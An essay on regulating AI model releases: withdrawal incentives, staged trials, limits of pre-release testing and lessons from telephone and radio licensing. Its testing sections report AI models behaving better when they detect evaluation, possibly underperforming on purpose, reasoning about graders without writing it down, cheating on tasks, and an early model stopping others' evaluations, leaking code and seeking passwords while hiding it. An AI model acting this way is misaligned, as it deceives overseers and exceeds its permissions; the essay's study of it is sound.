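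An authority's power to withdraw a model after release can also discourage useful products. Suppose a company could build a model for diagnosing rare diseases. It would earn 10 if the model stayed in use and lose 30 if the authority withdrew it after hospitals had adopted it. If the company puts the chance of withdrawal at 30 per cent, it expects to lose 2 on average, so it doesn't build the model, however much patients might have gained.

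In such a case, the regulator may do better to promise not to reopen its decision. This makes sense only if the activity is beneficial on average even if it can't be withdrawn, and if the company gains less from it than society does. Ottaviani and Wickelgren point out that compensating the company would be better still, because the regulator could then keep its power to act. The regulator could also promise to judge the product leniently later, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it had done so.

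Frontier developers compete to release their models, so few seem to need this encouragement. A more serious problem is that companies can make withdrawal more expensive. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval and later began to integrate the two platforms, so that a break-up would cost more. They show that a company facing possible reversal will make its activity harder to undo than is good for society. An AI developer could do this by persuading hospitals to scrap their older software, or by publishing the model's parameters. An authority that plans to rely on withdrawal therefore has a reason to set conditions before release, such as requiring hospitals to keep a substitute ready.

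### When the developer is more optimistic than the authority

A group of economists has changed its recommendation for regulating AI after changing its assumptions about what developers believe. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) assumed that the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. In their model, the developer chooses how novel its algorithm will be, and the more novel it is, the more uncertain the harm to other people. A trial with a small group of users reveals that harm.

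In this version, requiring approval is not enough, because developers bear little of the harm and still design algorithms that are too risky. Unlimited liability would solve this. If the law instead caps a developer's payments at its revenue, combining compulsory trials with liability comes close to the best outcome. After the trial, the developer knows how harmful its algorithm is. If damages would take all its revenue, it gains nothing by selling, so even capped liability makes it withdraw the algorithm.

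In a new version with the same title, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic than society and that the regulator can't observe their beliefs. Liability now fails even if developers can pay in full, because optimistic developers expect to pay little. Taxing the expected harm in advance also fails, because the correct tax would depend on what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

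Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule with two stages. If there is little uncertainty, the regulator allows immediate release. Otherwise it permits only a trial, with the number of users limited so that what it learns justifies the expected harm. It then uses the results to decide between general release and withdrawal. The rule works even if the developer is very optimistic, because the regulator limits the number of users directly. If a release can't be reversed, the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid the rest. The researchers see a voluntary version of such a trial in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026.

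The new assumption about beliefs explains only part of the change. In the 2026 model, the developer has already designed its algorithm, so the model omits the choice of how risky to make it. Approval failed in the 2023 version because of that choice. An authority that controlled only trials and releases might still receive overly risky AI models, and liability could still influence what developers build.

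The trial also has to reveal the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harms that are certain to appear only when the whole population uses the product. A trial with a few thousand people might show that a companion app makes some of them lonelier, but it would provide little evidence of how the same model could affect a national election. They also judge outcomes by society's beliefs, which their regulator shares. If those beliefs were too pessimistic, the regulator would block good models, and the researchers' calculation would still count this as the best outcome.

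### When somebody has to look for the harm

In the worked example, monitoring found every bad model after two months without anyone having to decide to investigate. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models investigation as a choice. A company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it could do harm, and more investigation makes the product less likely to succeed. The regulator can investigate only after the product is on the market. It can fine the company if it has proof of harm, and it may be able to ban the product without proof.

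The right mix of fines, bans and investigation budgets can make the regulator act efficiently, but the company then does no investigation of its own. If the expected harm is modest, an efficient regulator leaves an unexamined product on sale, so investigating could only expose the company to a fine.

If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose safety is unknown, so the company wants to show that its own product is acceptable. But this regulator cares about consumers and not profits, so it investigates hard enough only if it can take the company's entire profit as a fine whenever it allows a product. The company then has nothing to gain from the evidence.

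To make companies look for harm, the government has to let the regulator make some inefficient decisions, such as banning products without proof and keeping fines low enough that companies profit from showing their evidence. In numerical examples with a product worth 2 to society, accepting these decisions is worthwhile only when the expected harm reaches about 1.65. Requiring evidence before market entry would give companies a much stronger reason to investigate, because they would earn nothing without that evidence. But Figueroa and colleagues find that companies would then investigate too much and put too little into development.

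The result fits asbestos better than a hosted AI model. Figueroa and colleagues assume that nobody can easily modify the product after discovering the harm, but an AI developer can often add a filter or retrain the model, and so has some reason to find faults early. They also assume that extra spending on development raises the chance of success fairly regularly. Technologies with "emergent capabilities", in which breakthroughs come suddenly as developers scale up, may violate this assumption, and the paper's model could then have several possible outcomes instead of one.

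Competition makes each company investigate possible harm less, because it may lose the market if it diverts resources to investigation. If luck largely decides who wins, two rivals may still be more likely than a monopolist to discover the harm, since either of them could find it. But in one numerical example, a monopolist devotes 47.5 per cent of its resources to investigation, while two rivals devote nothing when luck plays only a small part. If testing were compulsory for both rivals, neither would fall behind the other by investigating.

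## Can tests before release show what a model will be able to do?

In the worked example, we assumed that the two-month test caught half of the bad models. An authority that bases licences on tests needs to know how much real tests reveal.

People who doubt pre-release tests argue that capabilities jump as models grow, that testers underestimate the models they test, and that customers will use models in ways no tester tried. If capabilities jump, an authority has little basis for licensing a training run in advance. If testers underestimate models, the authority may approve a release it should have refused. Unforeseen uses would remain a problem even if the authority measured every capability perfectly.

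### Do capabilities jump as models grow?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply.

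Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often creates the jump. Suppose an answer takes ten steps and earns credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each step right independently with probability p, its expected score is p^10.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
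| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The skill in the left column improves steadily, while the score in the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, a true score of 0.1 per cent would usually show up as zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, much of the apparent jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the supposedly emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods.

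This helps forecasters, who can watch the individual steps for early warning, but it is less reassuring for a regulator. An attack on a power grid that fails at the ninth step may do no damage, so the danger depends on the chance of completing every step, shown in the right-hand column, and that does rise suddenly. Small errors in forecasting each step also become large errors in forecasting the whole attack. A forecaster who expects 90 per cent success on each step would predict a 35 per cent chance of a complete attack, but if the success rate turns out to be 95 per cent, the true chance is 60. And partial credit is only possible if somebody has thought of the ability and written a test for it.

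### Forecasting the next model

Researchers can now predict the general pace of progress fairly well. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year.

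The rate at which time horizons grow is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A regulator could therefore estimate when models will reach twice today's horizon without knowing today's horizon precisely.

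Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Trends can also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compared the company's models on a combined index of many tests and found that progress in the period leading up to Claude Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison started. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected a weaker model. Professional forecasters have been surprised too. In August 2026 the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project gave a 50 per cent chance that AI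 would be able to replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. By November, after learning of an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026)).

An authority can learn little about any one danger from an average trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train on them directly. It warns that progress in other skills may not have sped up in the same way. An authority can't use a forecast that next year's models will handle longer programming tasks to determine whether those models will be able to troubleshoot a failed laboratory culture.

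### Models that outgrow their tests

Once a model exists, testers can examine it directly, but they are running out of tasks hard enough to show its limits. METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its progress report (2026). Kinniment and colleagues have added longer ones, on which the best public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours. Such tasks are expensive, since an evaluator who times two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours has to pay for 3,200 hours of work.

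When there are few tasks near a model's limit, the estimate is very uncertain. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. A model at the bottom of that range can do an afternoon's work alone, and one at the top can do more than a working week's. The choice of statistical method also matters more. A correction that METR (2026) explained in March lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and affected older ones less.

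Work that requires judgement is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 just above its standard for designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-score tasks will remain difficult to establish.

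### What better elicitation adds

A model may score low on a test because the testers failed to bring out an ability it has. Davidson and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a finished model, such as generating many answers and picking the best. They measured each gain by the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect. For most techniques this was more than fivefold, and for some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training cost.

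These gains make thresholds based on training compute less meaningful. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations falls below the 10^26 threshold in several American proposals, but a technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute could make it perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26.

The same problem affects current models. When outside partners tested Mythos Preview's ability to attack computer systems, its results kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, so Anthropic calls these results a lower bound. A separate test of AI research ran short of time, and Anthropic also treats that result as a lower bound.

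A test's design can also make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic gave several models a list of crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to turn one into a working attack. When it removed the two most useful bugs, which should have made the task harder, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had focused on those two bugs because they looked promising, but could not exploit them. With the bugs gone, it explored the others more thoroughly.

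Later abilities are even harder to predict from tests before release when a model learns from experience. ByteDance's EdgeBench uses tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at first, and measures how fast each one improves with practice. The speed of learning has doubled every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. A licence test that recorded only first attempts at these tasks would give the older and newer models about the same score.

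An authority can narrow this gap. It can require developers to test a version without safeguards, as Anthropic does for biological risks, so that evaluators don't mistake refusals for inability. It can also ask how the score changes as the model gets more computing time. If the score is still rising when the computing budget runs out, it is only a minimum estimate of what the model can do. Even with a larger budget, tests before release can't show what the model could do with techniques invented later.

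### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as an evaluation, and more when it did not. The researchers altered the reasoning themselves, so the finding is evidence that recognizing a test causes the change in behavior. The result suggests that tests make models look better behaved than they will be in use.

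Anthropic looked for the same suspicion of being tested in Mythos Preview's internal activity, and found it in about 29 per cent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The company thinks this rate is low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, give a reasonably complete picture. I am less sure, because the scenarios that give a model the most reason to misbehave may also look the most artificial, and an average over all transcripts would not show this.

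The greater worry for a licence based on capabilities is that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances that the results were not misleading (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025)). Reviewing written reasoning works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. In a small number of Mythos Preview's training episodes, Anthropic found internal signs that the model was reasoning about how a grader would score its work, but none of this reasoning appeared in the written text.

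Cheating also makes test scores harder to interpret. The Center for AI Safety reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same setting. Counting these attempts as successes may overstate the model's ability, while counting them as failures may understate it.

### What ten thousand clean trials prove

If a model refuses all of 10,000 harmful test requests, drawn at random from those that users will make, its failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 10,000 refusals is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000.

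Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure is about 3/n. If users make a million such attempts a day, a limit of 3 in 10,000 allows up to 300 failures a day. To reduce that to one a day, the tester would need three million trials without a failure. The same arithmetic limits what a drug trial can show about rare side effects.

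Anthropic's main automated audit of Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions, so a fault that appeared in one session in 10,000 would have had about a one-in-five chance of turning up. The company improves on random sampling by building situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, which helps if its staff think of the situations that trigger the fault.

The rule also assumes that each trial is independent and that later attempts will resemble the test. Attackers break both assumptions because they change their wording after each refusal, keep whatever works and share it. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards. A random test of 10,000 prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, but an attacker who finds one can reuse it, as can everyone who reads about it, and for them the safeguards may fail close to 100 per cent of the time.

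Expert testers who imitate attackers are better suited to this problem. They can report how much effort they made and whether it succeeded, for instance that ten skilled people tried for six weeks and failed. Nobody can convert that result into a failure rate for the public, and after release thousands of people may try for months.

### What Anthropic knew about Mythos Preview, and when

The case of Claude Mythos Preview is good evidence that tests can reveal a dangerous capability in time. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use it widely, which it had not done for any earlier model. The reviewers looked for signs that the model might act against the company's interests, found no coherent harmful goals, and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

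Testing then showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write working attacks on them with little human help. By 7 April, when Anthropic published the system card, it had decided to withhold the model from general release. It gave access only to selected partners, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Testing let the company learn what the model could do without anyone outside suffering an attack.

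Standard tests contributed little to this. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in Anthropic's version of the Cybench test on all ten attempts, which showed only that the test was too easy. The Firefox test was more informative because Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so very reliably. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so a working attack in the test was not a complete attack on a real user.

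In tests by outside testers, the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but nobody was defending the network. The model failed a test on a simulated industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated computer environment).

These tests worked because Anthropic already knew which danger to look for and a computer can check whether an attack runs. But Anthropic restricted the model even though it states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework in which it sets risk thresholds, did not require it to. A licensing authority that had copied only those requirements would have had no grounds to refuse a general release.

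Anthropic acknowledges that the 24-hour review missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged only while staff were using the model under monitoring. When an employee asked an early version to stop one evaluation, it also stopped everyone else's similar evaluations. Another time, the model posted internal code publicly against the user's wishes. Some early versions searched for passwords they had not been given, and in rare cases tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic says the review missed the behaviour because it was rare, the automated tester could not convincingly imitate very long sessions, and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of ordinary work. The company trained later versions to reduce these problems.

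The restriction also gained less time than it may seem. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against cyber misuse, and somebody bypassed them within days. Trusted organisations kept access to a version without those safeguards. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later model, Anthropic still warns that general release of models as capable as Mythos Preview carries risks. For such a release, an authority has to judge whether the safeguards will withstand determined attackers, which is much harder to test than whether the model can write an attack.

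### When real work differs from the test

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is in practice. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two that led its capability index. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Ramez Naam calculates that the task lengths projected from benchmarks at 80 per cent reliability are 33 times those OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those measured at Google. These ratios are rough because office work and benchmark tasks differ in many ways. Still, an authority that relied on benchmarks alone could refuse to license a model over an ability it doesn't have in practice.

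The gap may not protect anyone for long. In October 2025, the best model completed 2.5 per cent of the Remote Labor Index, a set of projects typical of paid remote work, to a professional standard. Eight months later, according to the Center for AI Safety, Fable 5 completed 16.1 per cent. An attacker may also need a much less reliable model than an employer does, since one success in fifty attempts can be enough if the failures have no consequences for the attacker.

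### What a licence can rest on

A licence can reasonably depend on tests with easily checked results for a short list of known dangers, such as a model's ability to break into a standard computer system. A positive result is strong evidence because testers have seen the model do the task, but a negative result is weaker evidence, and it weakens further as methods for drawing out a model's abilities improve.

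Tests protect much less against rare failures, attackers who adapt, and odd behaviour that appears only after hours of unsupervised work. They also reveal little about harm that depends on the user, as with companion apps. More testing would help with some of these problems. An authority that approves a model because it failed a dangerous task should still set a date to repeat the test with the best methods then available.

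## What licensing of telephone and radio services prevented and cost

An authority that tests AI models before release delays them. Telephone and radio regulation provides evidence on the losses such delays cause and the harm they prevent, because governments required advance permission for most of the twentieth century and later dropped much of the requirement. "Telecom licensing" covers three separate controls.

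| Control | What it allows | Harm it was meant to prevent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to operate | Running a network or selling a service over it | Abuse of monopoly power, loss of service in unprofitable areas |
| Right to use spectrum | Transmitting on certain frequencies in a certain area | Interference with other users |
| Equipment approval | Connecting a type of device to the network | Injury to telephone workers, damage to equipment, billing faults, worse service for other people |

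Uncontrolled broadcasting harmed radio listeners. In 1926 a federal court and then the attorney general concluded that the US government had no power to refuse radio licences or assign frequencies. Almost 200 new stations went on the air in about seven months. Some broadcasters switched frequencies or raised their power, and many listeners heard several stations at once. Congress restored control in February 1927.

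### The late arrival of mobile phones

The best-known estimates of what licensing cost concern mobile phones. In *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, Hausman (1997) writes that the technology was ready in the early 1970s, but American service began only in 1983. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecommunications, could not decide whether to give the telephone company AT&T a monopoly, exclude it or let it compete. The FCC eventually chose to allow two operators per city, one of them the local telephone company.

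The FCC then had to pick the other operator. It first held hearings where applicants argued over who had planned the best network. When the hearings looked likely to become too slow, the FCC encouraged applicants to form partnerships, and it later held lotteries for the smaller markets. Hausman puts the total delay at seven to ten years. Meanwhile, people in Japan and Scandinavia were using mobile phones based on AT&T's inventions.

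To estimate the loss, Hausman first calculated how much customers gained from having mobile phones. Someone who would pay $90 a month but is charged $50 gains $40, which economists call consumer surplus. He compared prices and subscriber numbers in the 30 largest US markets from 1989 to 1993, and found that a 1 per cent rise in price reduced the number of subscribers by about 0.51 per cent.

If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the last customer leaves when the price has risen by 1/0.51, or 196 per cent. That is about $96 on the average monthly bill of $48.84. The average customer's gain is half of this, or $48 a month, which comes to about $24 billion a year for 42 million subscribers. Hausman estimated $50 billion using a curved demand line, on which some customers would pay far more.

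He also raised the lower figure to $31 billion because some customers were already paying $125 a month. But $24 billion seems safer, because the calculation should use the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the average bill, and $125 is a full price, not that gap.

Hausman then asked what consumers lost in 1983 because mobile phones had not already been on sale for ten years.

| Assumption about 1983 | Loss in that year, in 1994 dollars |
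| --- | --- |
| Same price and number of customers as in 1994 | $49.8 billion |
| Price 50% higher, so fewer customers | $33.5 billion |
| Price 50% higher and demand half as great | $16.7 billion |

He put the loss over the whole delay at close to $100 billion. According to the Council of Economic Advisers' *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000), an earlier study by the consultants Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley (1991) estimated a loss of $86 billion for a ten-year delay, or about 2 per cent of US GDP in 1983. The Council cited both studies when it urged the government to release spectrum for the next generation of phones.

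Two economists criticised Hausman's estimates in comments published with his paper. Ariel Pakes objected that the result depends on how many people would buy at prices nobody has charged, which cannot be determined from the data. He also wanted an estimate of any benefits of the delay. But he found the lower figure believable, and called a loss of around $20 billion staggering.

Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, thought prices might have been far more than 50 per cent higher with an earlier launch. A handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. Spread over three years, that is $72 a month against $7, excluding call charges. He also pointed out the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given the spectrum to a single operator. An earlier launch might therefore have meant a monopoly, and the delay gave the FCC time to change its mind.

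These objections make the $100 billion total doubtful, but the loss was probably still very large. The FCC could hardly have known this. AT&T predicted around the time of its break-up in the early 1980s that there would be about 1 million mobile subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996. Even a careful official using the best available forecast would have greatly underestimated the cost of waiting.

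### Other costs of waiting

Allowing only two operators per city also kept prices high. Prices did not fall substantially until the FCC auctioned more licences in the mid-1990s. The price of a minute went from 57 cents in 1993 to 12 cents in 2002. Hazlett (2003), in *Is Federal Preemption Efficient in Cellular Phone Regulation*, attributes the fall to new competitors and to mergers that joined hundreds of local licence areas into national networks. Hazlett was an adviser to a firm that had consulted for Verizon Wireless, which had an interest in the argument about mergers. The Council of Economic Advisers agrees that competition mattered, but also credits digital technology, which let operators carry more calls on the same spectrum.

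The need for regulatory permission also delayed voicemail. In 1981 the FCC refused to let AT&T offer voicemail as part of its ordinary telephone service, because it feared that AT&T would subsidise it with income from local calls. A court order then barred the local telephone companies from providing it until 1988. Hausman estimates that the delay lasted five to seven years and that voicemail was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers, or $480 million if the demand curve is a straight line.

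Rosston suggested that withholding permission may have helped the FCC press the telephone companies to open their networks to competitors. Hausman replied that this used consumers as pawns. A regulator that can refuse a licence can use that power to bargain over something else, and the delay is then unrelated to any danger in the product.

More recent estimates often come from groups with a stake in the result. T-Mobile won spectrum at auction in 2022, but the FCC's legal authority to run auctions lapsed before it had issued the licences. According to Dano (2023), in *T-Mobile*, a report prepared for the company estimated that the delay could cost Americans up to $42 billion. The Mercatus Center, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, put the cost of federal spectrum management at $77 billion or more in higher prices and missing services. That figure measures the burden on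 consumers, so judging spectrum licensing as a whole also requires counting the interference that licensing prevents.

### From the operator's veto to the maker's own declaration

Equipment approval has the clearest record of what happens when control before sale is relaxed. AT&T's terms of service once banned customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied. The ban even covered the Hush-a-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. In 1956 a federal appeals court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

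AT&T rewrote its terms but kept a broad ban on devices that connected its network to other systems. The ban covered the Carterfone, which linked a telephone call to a two-way radio so that, for example, someone in an office could talk to a worker in the field. Its inventor sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, although customers who used one risked losing their telephone service.

AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for a network unless it controlled every part. *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (FCC, 1968) rejected this argument and struck down the ban on outside devices, mainly because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Telephone companies could still set reasonable technical standards and block devices that caused real damage, but they could no longer forbid a device merely because nobody had shown them it was safe.

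A panel convened by the Computer Science and Engineering Board (1970) of the National Academy of Sciences still concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network as it then existed. AT&T had meanwhile begun to require customers to connect their own equipment through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. By 1978 more than a million of these devices were in use, according to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE*.

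The evidence of harm was weak. In 1973 the national association of state regulators and 17 state commissions published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. A long list of faults is poor evidence against one group of devices unless the others fail less often, and the same is true of lists of AI incidents.

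Officials could also be too relaxed. When a company called Phonemate wanted to connect an answering machine directly to the telephone network, the FCC assumed that a machine powered by four batteries could not harm the network, but its faulty design could have done so in some circumstances. AT&T agreed to supply a protective circuit that Phonemate would build into every machine.

In 1975 the FCC replaced the compulsory protective devices with a registration programme based on 112 pages of procedures and specifications. A manufacturer registered a model once, and customers could then plug in any unit of that model. The programme also covered equipment that telephone companies supplied, so they could not hold competitors to a stricter standard than their own products met. The Fourth Circuit upheld the programme in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977).

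Opening the network allowed customers to connect modems, fax machines and answering machines, which Cybertelecom (2016) calls one of the necessary preconditions for the Internet. In 1968, the value of letting people attach a modem at home would have been very hard to estimate. Some unforeseen uses of general-purpose AI models will also be valuable, although unforeseen uses are usually treated as a reason for caution. A rule that forbids everything not yet examined would block those valuable uses along with the harmful ones.

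The FCC stopped approving equipment after 25 years of registration. *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001) replaced about 130 pages of technical criteria with a few pages of principles, above all that equipment must not cause any of the four harms listed in the table. Industry bodies now write the detailed criteria. A manufacturer can either pay a private body to certify a product or test the product and sign a declaration that it complies.

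Testing laboratories and some telephone companies asked the FCC to require, at a minimum, that an accredited laboratory test products. The laboratories' association reported that between 22 and 50 per cent of products failed a volume-control test on first submission. The FCC's *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Part 68 of the Commission's Rules* (2002) rejected the request, citing "few documented problems" with unaccredited testing and arguing that manufacturers had to fix any failure before sale.

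That answer is only partly convincing, because a manufacturer with a poor laboratory may never discover the failure. But the association stood to gain from more testing, and its figures did not show that accreditation would help. After the FCC stopped checking products in advance, it relied on penalties rather than accreditation to keep manufacturers responsible for compliance. A manufacturer must keep its test records for ten years after production ends, and it can lose its right to sell the product even if it trusted its laboratory in good faith.

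### Europe's general authorisation

In 2002, the European Union replaced individual licences for telecom networks and services with a general authorisation, as described in EU Monitor's *Directive 2002/20*. A company that meets the published conditions may start work without waiting for a decision. A country can require the company to notify the regulator first, but must not use the regulator's acknowledgement as a form of approval.

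Regulators can still demand information, impose fines and, after serious and repeated breaches, stop a company from operating. They can also act at once against an immediate and serious threat to public safety. Under a separate scheme, countries could still grant individual rights to use frequencies and telephone numbers where necessary, for example to avoid harmful interference. The directive applied until December 2020, when a broader telecoms code with the same basic approach replaced it.

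The effect on prices and entry is hard to isolate, because most EU countries had already opened their telephone markets to full competition in 1998. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services* offers a more direct comparison from Indiana. When the state moved away from regulation based on a company's rate of return, new services appeared three times as fast, and expected approval delays nearly disappeared. But the reform also changed how the company could earn money, so faster approval was probably not the only cause of the increase, and the number of new services does not measure how useful or harmful they were.

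A general authorisation could be a middle option for AI. Developers could release most models after notifying an authority, subject to standing duties and the authority's power to intervene, while a few especially dangerous kinds of model would need individual permission. The AI Act already imposes a similar notification duty. To require individual permission, however, someone would have to identify the dangerous kinds in advance, which is much easier for radio frequencies than for hidden capabilities.

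### 5G and aircraft altimeters

When a regulator grants a licence, it can also miss a danger that depends on someone else's equipment. In early 2020 the FCC decided to open frequencies between 3.7 and 3.98 gigahertz, part of the C-band, to 5G mobile networks. Aircraft measure their height above the ground with radio altimeters, which operate between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. Pilots need that measurement most when landing in poor visibility. The FCC judged that the gap between the two bands, together with limits on transmitter power, would protect the altimeters.

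In October 2020 an aviation standards group warned of a major risk that 5G would interfere with altimeters, because some picked up signals from outside their own band. The FCC went ahead with the auction, which raised about $81 billion. In December 2021 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restricted certain low-visibility landings where 5G might interfere.

The two agencies disagreed partly because they placed the burden of proof differently. The FCC wanted convincing evidence that interference was likely before it would restrict a valuable use of spectrum, while the FAA wanted evidence that each altimeter was safe before it would let pilots depend on it. Neither approach was unreasonable, but nobody had settled the difference before the companies paid for their licences.

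AT&T and Verizon twice postponed their launch, then began service on 19 January 2022 with some transmitters near airports switched off. Several foreign airlines cancelled flights to the United States. The FAA checked altimeters model by model and by the end of January had cleared about 90 per cent of the US commercial fleet for most low-visibility landings. Airlines fitted filters or replaced weaker altimeters over the next year and a half, and the phone companies gradually removed most of their restrictions.

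Investigators have not attributed any crash to 5G interference, which could mean either that the precautions worked or that they were unnecessary. The dispute showed that a technical standard for the transmitter was not enough, because the harm also depended on the quality of thousands of receivers. An AI authority would face a similar problem if it licensed a model without knowing which hospitals, banks or power companies would connect it to fragile systems.

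Limiting a licence after granting it also has a cost. In 2011 LightSquared wanted to build a mobile network on frequencies next to those used by GPS, and makers of GPS equipment objected that it would interfere with their receivers. Bazelon (2011), in *Cost of Regulatory Risk for Wireless Spectrum Values*, argued on LightSquared's side that blocking the network would reduce the value of spectrum licences generally, because buyers would fear later changes in policy.

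The FCC moved to block it anyway in 2012, and the company went bankrupt. Its successor, Ligado, won approval for a lower-power network in 2020 over the Defense Department's objections but went bankrupt in 2025 without building it.

Bazelon's warning is consistent with Ottaviani and Wickelgren's finding that a regulator's ability to reverse its decisions can discourage useful products. Writing conditions into the licence from the start can reduce this problem, because a buyer who knows that the authority may lower the permitted transmission power can offer less for the licence.

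### How far the comparison holds for AI

The estimates for mobile phones are a poor guide to the cost of licensing AI models. Two operators can't use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other, so the FCC had to choose between applicants, and that choice caused much of the delay. Releasing one AI model doesn't prevent the release of another, so an AI authority could approve every applicant that met its standard, without hearings to choose between them.

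The incentives behind the delay are more relevant to AI. Hausman found that the FCC never compared the value of voicemail to customers with the harm it feared, and Pakes noted that no institution had an explicit incentive to bring in new products on time. An AI authority could be just as slow, since officials are likely to get more blame for a visible accident than for delaying a useful product that nobody has seen. A fixed deadline for decisions would help, as long as missing it did not automatically release a dangerous model.

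Interference is also easier to define than most harm from AI. Engineers can measure a signal's strength at a given frequency and distance, repeat the measurement, and usually end the interference by turning off the transmitter. Even so, the altimeter dispute was difficult. No comparable instrument measures how much a companion app contributes to a user's loneliness, and turning off a developer's servers does not stop copies of an open-weight model.

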